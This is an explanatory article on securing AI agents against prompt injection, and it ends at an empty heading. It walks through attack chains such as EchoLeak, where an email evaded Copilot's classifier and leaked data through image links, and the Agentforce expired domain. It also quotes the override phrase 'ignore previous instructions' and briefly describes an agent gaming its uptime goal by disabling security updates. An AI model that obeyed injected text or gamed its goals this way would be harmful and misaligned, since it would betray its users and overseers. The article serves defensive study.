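# Secure-by-design AI agents and why security investment trails AI capability

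## AI agents, prompt injection and what secure by design means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a web browser, a command line or a payment system, so that it can take actions as well as write text. If a chatbot misreads a request, the user gets a bad answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake can move money or delete files. An outsider who controls some of what the agent reads can also try to cause such actions on purpose. Secure by design is the term government cybersecurity agencies use for building a product so that its structure limits harm and its maker, not the customer, carries most of the burden of keeping it secure. For agents, this practice is young and, by the industry's own account, lagging. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes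 agents as advancing rapidly while security solutions "strive to keep pace".

### The parts of an agent

"Agent" has no settled definition and products differ, but most have the same five parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and applies limits. The tools do the work in the outside world. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions. Outside data consists of the web pages, documents and messages that the agent reads and that neither its maker nor its user wrote.

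Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's mail and reply to anything that needs an answer. The harness combines the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, any relevant notes from memory, and the user's request into one long text. The model processes this text and produces more text, in this case a tool call, which is a request for software to carry out an action, here fetching the unread messages. The harness recognises the format, contacts the mail server with the user's credentials, and appends the dozen messages it gets back to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. It might write the summary, followed by a new tool call containing the recipient and body of a reply. The harness sends that email and adds a line confirming that it went out, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

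The model can act on the mail server only through the harness, where a few lines of ordinary code could check or refuse each action. This is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point. The problem is that when the model drafts a reply, it reads the user's request and a dozen messages from other people, some of them strangers, as a single run of text. If the harness also saves notes from those messages to memory, the notes will turn up again in later sessions, even after the user has deleted the mail.

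### Prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Goodside instructed the model to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!" instead. The model output "Haha pwned!!", and it did so again after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks.

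The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named this "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He explained that it mattered in practice because developers were already building products that added users' text to the developers' own prompts. Willison has since credited another user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months earlier.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the system (direct injection), as in Goodside's experiment, or it can arrive in content that an agent reads while working for somebody else (indirect injection). Indirect injection matters more for agents because the attacker needs no access to the system and the victim does nothing wrong.

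In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tried it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. When the assistant was open in the Edge browser's sidebar, instructions on a web page could steer it even if the text was invisible to the user. They also described how an injection could spread like a worm if an email assistant read a message containing instructions to forward it. They argued that when a model retrieves outside text, processing that text is comparable to running a stranger's program. Their demonstrations established that the attack could work on a product in public use, but not how often it succeeds.

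One of the dozen messages in the inbox might carry a hidden paragraph telling the agent to collect sensitive mail and forward it to an outside address. If the model then outputs a tool call that does so, the harness receives a well-formed request from its own model. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in a Microsoft office assistant, allowed this kind of attack. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar email case to illustrate what practitioners call the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three stops this attack, but it also makes an email agent less useful, because users want all three.

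Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that when a chatbot becomes an agent with tools, injection becomes "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Whether the model has read malicious text matters less than whether someone with the right to order the resulting action ordered it.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

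Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites that goes back to the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless programmer builds a query by joining strings together, so that a visitor's username lands in the middle of a command:

`select * from users where username = '` + username + `'`

An attacker enters `'; drop table users;` as the username. The quotation mark closes the string early, the semicolon ends the query, and the database runs the rest as a new command, which deletes the table.

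Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes `select * from users where username = ?` and supplies the username separately. The query's structure is fixed before the username goes in, so nothing in the username can alter it. The database treats the attacker's string as a username that matches nobody. The system doesn't have to recognise an attack, so a cleverer attacker gains nothing. Narisetty and colleagues group SQL injection with other flaws that arise when one channel carries both commands and data, including buffer overflows (data spilling into a program's control memory) and cross-site scripting (a visitor's text running as code on a web page). Structural changes dealt with those too, using memory that the processor will not execute and encoding that stops a browser from treating text as code. In their table of remedies, Narisetty and colleagues mark prompt injection as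 "(open)".

In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar for models, with separate slots for instructions and data. But one GPT-3 variant already took "instruction" and "input" as separate fields, and injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 he had concluded that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

The reason lies in how a model processes text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. The model computes the likely next token from the whole sequence. In a standard model, the token "forward" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger hid it in an email. Developers add markers that label each stretch of text as system, user or tool output, but the markers are tokens too. The model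 learns in training how to respond to them, and no parser enforces the distinction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) traces successful injections to this weakness, which leads the model to mistake the source of the text, and reports that the degree of confusion predicts which attacks succeed.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing boundary between instructions and data by changing the model's architecture. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged, but splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees. The same word is then represented differently from the first layer onward, depending on whether it came from the instructions or the data. The surrounding software labels each token as one or the other, so an attacker cannot forge the label by typing a marker. The paper tests six open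 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned in this way with no training against attacks, and compares them with the same models using ordinary markers and a prompt explaining which part was which. On four standard sets of indirect injections, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) changed as follows.

| Set of attacks | Ordinary markers | With ASIDE |
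|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

That is a real gain for a small change, but it falls far short of what a parameterised query provides. The rotation clearly marks where each token came from. Because the later layers' behaviour is learned in training, though, nothing guarantees that they will use that signal correctly every time.

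*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that hold instructions and data in one shared space without enforced separation. The proof does not rule out a low failure rate in these models, or a guarantee from a mechanism outside the model.

No marker would fully solve the problem, because the user in the inbox example asked for replies to anything that needs an answer, so the agent has to act on requests in other people's messages. A colleague's "please send me the slides" is data that ought to lead to an action. A database programmer knows in advance that a username is never a command, but an assistant has to decide which requests to act on based on what the user would have wanted, and strangers have an incentive to write messages that make this hard to judge.

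David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He advises designers to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to consider keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though the flaw could be fixed.

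Defences can be model-level or system-level. A model-level defence relies on the model to recognise or refuse bad instructions, through training, prompting or filters. A system-level defence is ordinary code outside the model that enforces a rule whatever the model outputs, as in CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Secure-by-design agents rely heavily on system-level defences.

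### Built in, switched on, or added later

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the official definition of "secure by design" in April 2023 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) defines secure-by-design products as ones built to protect reasonably against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. It bases this definition on three principles: makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes; practise "radical transparency and accountability", for instance by keeping complete public records of their products' flaws; and organise themselves so that senior executives treat security as a business priority. These principles mostly concern how companies behave and what they pay for, and the document lists engineering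 tactics after them.

Secure by default is narrower and means that a product ships with its protective settings already on, at no extra charge, as cars come with seat belts. The agencies write that the kind of security they want cannot be "bolted on" later. They contrast both approaches with the industry's habit of releasing a product, waiting for someone to find the vulnerabilities, and leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense.

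In a secure-by-design version of the email agent, a stranger's message has no way to make the agent send mail to a new address. A version that is only secure by default can do this, but the maker ships it with that ability turned off and warns customers who turn it on. With protection after release, the maker adds a filter for suspicious phrases once customers have reported leaks.

An expanded version, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview: Vulnerable by design*, followed in October 2023, with more countries taking part. It says the principles also apply to makers of AI systems, though some practices "may need modification". It describes a common way patching fails, in which a maker fixes one place where hostile input gets through and attackers find another because the underlying cause remains. Its example of removing a cause is the parameterised query, which has no equivalent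 inside a language model. An agent's maker can therefore accept all three principles and still lack the best-known tool for carrying them out.

The agencies acknowledge that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities and may cost more to develop. The word "reasonably" also leaves makers a lot of discretion. A stricter and more suitable test for agents is what the rest of the system would still prevent if an attacker had completely fooled the model.

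### Older principles that agents inherit

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers that can be used to answer that question. Three of them recur constantly in work on agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when something goes wrong. For example, an agent that summarises email gets permission to read the inbox but not to send messages.

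*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object for authority. The harness checks every outgoing email, even if an earlier one in the same session was approved. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is difficult for agents because a tool call comes from the model and contains no record of whether the user's words or a stranger's led to it. Software outside the model has to keep that record, known as provenance.

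*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system denies an action unless a rule allows it. For example, an agent may write only to addresses on an approved list. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because somebody complains when a designer forgets a permission, whereas a forgotten prohibition leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. David C's warning about filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" follows the same logic, since an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways.

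A *reference monitor* enforces these rules by checking every action before it takes effect. Anderson (1972) described it for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* and set three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. He found that a commercial operating system of the day failed this standard, partly because of its size, 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. In an agent, the monitor might be a short program between the model and the mail tool that compares each recipient with the approved list. A second language model set to watch the first does not qualify, because nobody can test it exhaustively and the text it inspects can manipulate it.

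Anderson also wrote that a system without security in its design from the start has "little chance" of becoming secure by retrofit. The 2023 guidance, by contrast, allows existing products to become secure over several iterations. Whether security can be added to an existing agent seems to depend on the component. Narisetty and colleagues point to research prototypes that add a monitor without changing the agent, so security can be added to the harness later. The mixing of instructions and data inside the model cannot be fixed this way.

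The last of the older ideas, the confused deputy, closely fits AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy* because it held authority from two sources and had no way to indicate which one it was using. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it, so that users could hand over only access they already had.

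An email agent that forwards private mail because a stranger told it to in a message is the same kind of confused deputy, since it uses its owner's authority to do what the stranger wants. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because, unlike Hardy's compiler, they cannot be repaired. He recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If this rule were applied strictly, an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, which is safe but rules out a fair part of what people buy such agents for.

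### Two different threats

Prompt injection requires an outside attacker, but an agent can also overstep its limits without one, while pursuing a task that its owner gave it in good faith. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. This is called specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

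The two can look identical from the outside, since a log shows the same forwarded email or altered setting. The defences against them overlap only in part. An outsider's attack involves hostile text, which a filter can look for and a record of provenance can catch. In the uptime case every instruction came from the rightful owner, so both defences would let the action through. Least privilege still works if the agent has no permission to change update settings. So does a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The Frontier Model Forum, whose brief is mainly about attacks, seems right to say only that its measures "may also be relevant" to harm of this kind.

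An agent that is itself looking for a way around a restriction also has more to work with than the sender of a malicious email, who usually gets a few attempts and sees little of what happens next. The agent works inside the harness, reads each error message, and can try one route after another for as long as the task runs. Anderson's panel described a similar threat. It complained that designers of the time had assumed a benign environment and meant their controls to contain accidents. It told them to plan for a user with legitimate access to the machine who could write any program and run it against the controls, as a coding agent with a command line can.

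## EchoLeak: an office assistant that could leak data without a click

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that a single malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, copies the passages that look relevant into the model's context (the text the model works from), and answers. The researchers' email made Copilot pick out the most sensitive material in that context and send it to an outside server.

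Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft the same month. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public sources (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made the first repairs in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. The flaw was publicly disclosed on June 11 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. The catalogue entry (reproduced in GCVE, 2025) lists two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, because its score counted no damage beyond the flawed component and no tampering with data.

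Microsoft said in its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) mirrors, that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to take any action. CISA also recorded no exploitation. A victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, so these assurances presumably rest on server records rather than a lack of complaints.

The "zero-click" attack still required the employee to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email, though many ordinary questions would work.

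### The chain, link by link

The attack depended on several design decisions, most of them reasonable on their own. The most basic was to put strangers' emails and private files into the same context. Copilot retrieved text that resembled the user's question, regardless of who wrote it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the account from the team that found the vulnerability, explains how they exploited this. They wrote one long email in sections, each headed as a guide to a common office subject such as onboarding or leave, so that Copilot would retrieve some part of it for questions on many topics.

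A rule about provenance would have broken this link. If Copilot answered questions about internal matters only from internal sources, and read outside mail only when the user asked about that mail, it would not normally process the hostile text and the secrets together. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses the authority of a more privileged one, which is the same confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

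Microsoft's main barrier against hostile mail was a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. The team got past it by phrasing the email as if the instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The assistant needs a structural rule that holds even when the classifier misses an attack, under which outside text may inform an answer but not decide where private data goes. CaMeL enforces a rule of this kind. Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. They present this as a hard separation, but it is a model-level defence that relies on the model following that instruction.

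The next barrier was a filter that removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. It caught links written in the usual form of Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, but missed another form that puts the address on a separate line. An attacker could have the model add stolen data to the end of such an address, and anyone who clicked the link would send the data to the attacker's server. A fail-safe default would have stopped this by having the software that displays answers remove every link whose destination is not on an approved list, whatever the notation.

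Images allowed data to leak without a click. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request includes the image's full address, which contained the stolen data. Copilot could not send email, but it could write an answer that made the employee's browser contact a server. Refusing to load remote images from model output would have blocked this route, though some answers would have appeared without images.

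Microsoft restricted where images could come from with a system-level defence called a content security policy, a list of domains that the browser may contact. The policy blocked the attacker's own domain, but the list included broad groups of Microsoft addresses. The team first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside page on request, though the victim had to accept an invitation first. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and that server contacted the attacker's. Least privilege applies to such a list as much as to a user account. The list should include only the particular services that the product needs, and none that forwards requests to an address the caller chooses.

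Finally, the email included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. The harness retrieves the documents, so it could list them itself, whatever the model writes. An employee might then have wondered why a stranger's message had contributed to an answer about salaries, though the list would not have prevented the leak.

Reddy and Gujral list in a table which controls would stop which steps of the attack. The table is based on reasoning, because they ran no experiments. In it, a strict content security policy stops the final leak and the internal-sources rule does not, although they write in the text that this rule would defeat the whole attack. The table and text are consistent only if each control in the table is assessed against a step the attacker has already reached. A designer would want both controls, because a mistake in one list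 was enough to defeat Microsoft's policy.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) gave a general account of such attacks in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The trifecta is private data, untrusted content and external communication, and he argued that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. Some products advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

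Willison also lists fourteen earlier cases of the same kind of leak, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including a Microsoft Copilot product in August 2024. Unlike those cases, EchoLeak needed no particular action from the victim and put few limits on what the attacker could take. The underlying weakness had been public for two years. By Willison's account, vendors fixed nearly all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the route the researchers had used to get data out.

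Meta turned the idea into a design rule later in 2025, borrowing the name from a policy for Chromium, the open-source browser. Under the Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's version, since changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injection. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions.

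Copilot had all three, though a designer might have missed the last because none of its tools sent messages. Data could instead leave through the way the browser displayed an answer. Microsoft could have complied by keeping outside mail out of any session that accessed internal files, or by preventing displayed answers from triggering outside requests. Removing access to private data would also have complied, but would have left Copilot with very little to offer.

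An agent that complies with the rule can still be unsafe. For example, the rule allows an agent to read strangers' text and change state if it has no access to private data, but a stranger could still use that agent to cause damage.

### Assistants that need all three

The obvious objection is that people buy assistants for exactly this combination. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes that the agents businesses already run often have all three elements of the trifecta. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions and so has a commercial interest, argues that following the Rule of Two rigidly makes a product worse. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical security agent at an AI company that has to look up a newly announced flaw online and check whether the company's training system uses the affected software. That agent may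 legitimately have access to both the company's model weights and the internet, which together give an attacker a way to steal the weights. The paper proposes a filter in ordinary code that refuses such combinations of permissions, which protects the weights but means someone has to do the lookup another way.

Willison argues in his running notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that an assistant's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to restrict without ruining the product. An assistant can read everything and still be unable to contact an unknown server. OpenAI did roughly this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. OpenAI says the setting is meant to stop data theft, and that injected text can still distort an answer. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode was for people at elevated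 risk and removed some functionality. In CISA's terms, it is not on by default. Willison likes the design, but infers that ChatGPT without it lacks robust protection against a determined attacker.

Microsoft has made a similar choice. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*, the company offers controls that block Copilot from accessing external emails or emails with sensitivity labels, which makes it somewhat less useful. Customers have to decide whether to enable them.

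Another defense is to divide the work among several agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes running each agent and each tool in its own isolated compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Most agent software runs everything in one process, so an attacker who hijacks one agent gains the powers of all of them. seL4 blocks any call that an agent has no explicit right to make, and in the proposed design a payment needs two agents. This limits what an attacker can do but does not rule out every attack. The team as a whole still reads untrusted text, holds private data and acts on the world. If the agent that reads untrusted text is hijacked, it could pass misleading text to the agent that makes payments.

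Meta's exception for human approval looks weaker than it did in 2025. According to Willison's notes, Anthropic published a study in August 2026 in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had a reason to publish an unflattering figure for people, because it was arguing for an automatic mode that would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result fits the common experience of clicking through permission boxes. Approval probably works better for rare, high-stakes actions than for routine ones.

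### Agentforce and the expired domain

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An attacker could put instructions in the description field of a public web form that potential customers use to send a company their details. The instructions stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent about that entry. The agent then collected other customers' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image. O'Reilly gives the severity as 9.4.

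Salesforce also had a policy limiting where images could come from, but a domain still on its list had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars. In Copilot's case, by contrast, the trusted address belonged to Microsoft and did more than the people who wrote the list had allowed for. Salesforce corrected its list and then added a check that keeps its agents from producing links to unapproved domains.

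The code enforcing both lists worked as written, but a system-level defence also depends on somebody writing the right rule and keeping it correct. Willison's notes describe other such failures. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact only approved domains, but in January 2026 researchers found that an attacker could exploit one of them, Anthropic's own. The attacker could supply a key to their own Anthropic account and have the agent upload the victim's files there. In May 2026 Microsoft's Copilot Cowork turned out to let an agent email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain remote images, so data could leak when the user opened an email.

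A rule for browsers also doesn't block requests that start outside the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. A hidden instruction in a Gmail message could make the agent send inbox data out directly from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might not have detected the leak by monitoring its own network.

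In June 2026, Microsoft recorded another command injection flaw in Copilot that let an outsider obtain data (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Writing about Google's rival office suite, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### How often attackers try it

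EchoLeak, Shadowleak and the Agentforce flaw were all demonstrated by researchers. The best evidence on injections planted by other people comes from scans of the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections themselves.

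Two further search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, typically by making it produce random numbers or other nonsense. Thousands more were instructions not to reuse the content or traps to reveal bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

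In April 2026 Google reported similar results from its own scan, which found few attempts at data theft and little sophistication. Its analysts concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale. They did find 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. By July, the security company Zscaler had found live sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

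These scans probably undercount the attacks that matter most. Both began by searching for familiar phrases, which could miss an email like EchoLeak's, which got past Microsoft's filter because it read like a note to a colleague. Neither scan covered private mailboxes, where an attacker seeking a particular company's files would send the text. Google's analysts say the numbers were low because injection used to be difficult and the AI systems it reached often could not carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. They expect more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

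## Testing trained and filtered defences against attackers who adapt

The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because the people who wrote it expected a classifier to check it. This was an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Published tests of model-level defences have mostly used fixed lists of known attacks instead, and developers reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences, tailoring the attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

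### Hierarchies, hardening and filters

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank the sources of its text, with the maker's system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. The developer trains the model on many conversations in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewards it for obeying the higher. An email agent trained this way should report a stranger's "forward me the latest invoices" to the user instead of obeying it. But the ranking still depends on markers that no parser enforces. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in which existing injections overcame the hierarchy at rates of 68% and 75% without any adaptation.

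Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version "model hardening". The company used an automated system to write injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's original request. It said this significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal work.

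An injection classifier is a second, usually much smaller model that scores text going into or out of the main model. The harness blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers typically build a classifier by fine-tuning BERT, an older and smaller language model, on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Classifiers are popular because a company can add one to an existing agent without changing the main model. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text.

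### Twelve defences, attacked a second time

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, chose twelve defences of four types. Ten deal with prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce forbidden material.

| Type | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
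| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The prompting defences add words to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted injections, the benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned model, was 2% on the same benchmark.

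The secret checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a dummy task alongside the suspect text and checks whether the model still completes it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. MELON gives the clearest measure of how much adapting helps an attacker, because the team attacked it both with and without knowledge of how it works. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

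The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the contestants collectively beat every scenario, while the team's automated search beat 69%. A scenario counted as beaten if even one contestant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, for the filters, let them see the detector's confidence score after each try, so these figures do not predict how often a criminal would succeed. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure the resources this took. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, and those procedures could differ, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the strongest of the twelve.

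### Why a good score on a fixed test misled

In most machine learning, a model that does well on familiar cases will do reasonably well on similar new ones, and partial success is still useful. Security defences can't rely on either, because attackers deliberately choose new cases that are unlike the old ones. Developers may also train a defence on the same attacks used in a fixed test, or on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences reported to have near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are "often among the easiest to ..." with new attacks. The same doubt applies to ASIDE's gains, which were measured on four standard sets of attacks.

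Attention Tracker, a detector outside the group of twelve, scored perfectly on standard benchmarks for telling injections from clean text. Narisetty and colleagues report that it missed 69% of injections on a different benchmark, and that a trivial adaptation raised the miss rate to 100%. The perfect score was accurate for the attacks in the standard benchmarks, but people took it as a measure of how well the detector works in general.

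Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like routine workplace notes, as EchoLeak's did, and nothing in their wording suggested an attack. More training data will not easily fix this, because a filter strict enough to stop these injections would also stop a good deal of ordinary correspondence. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either, though Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters for blocking unsophisticated attacks because they take few resources to run. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web are unsophisticated.

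Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them, already knew this. They had seen adaptive attacks defeat published defences for about a decade. They learned that training a model against a stored collection of attacks gives little protection. Generating new attacks against the current model at every stage of training gives some protection, but only against the kind of attack generated. Nasr and colleagues judge that tests of language-model defences had become "strictly *worse*" than the tests of ten years earlier.

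They ask developers to give testers full details of a defence, to spend time trying to break it by hand, and to release it in a form that outsiders can easily attack. They also warn against leaving the scoring to another model, because an attack can fool that model too. They checked their own successful attacks manually. Even if a defence survives thorough testing, a later attacker may still break it.

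### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

An attack success rate usually refers to a single attempt, but an attacker whose first email fails can send another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. Narisetty and colleagues describe the Opus figures as results for coding agents. This appears to be a mistake, since the model's system card, the safety report published with a release, lists Gray Swan's benchmark under tool use and Anthropic's coding tests under a separate heading.

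If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, and the gap widens with more attempts, so some cases must resist repeated attempts better than others.

A simple model fits the data surprisingly well. It assumes that attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and that each attempt in the other 63% has about a 7.5% chance of success.

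| Attempts | Measured | All cases equally weak | 37% of cases never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three measurements are too few to prove that any case is immune, and a model in which the resistant cases fail after a thousand attempts would fit about as well. Even so, if a company's agent is among the weak cases, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the 4.7% average suggests, and a persistent attacker will very probably succeed. The company cannot easily tell which group its agent is in.

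Attackers can also repeat an attempt with little effort. Sending one message to each of a hundred employees who use the same assistant gives an attacker a hundred attempts, and an injection on a public web page gets another attempt whenever an agent reads the page. Defenders can make repetition harder by logging failed injections and blocking their senders, but a benchmark that simply allows a hundred tries does not account for this.

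### The scores in 2026

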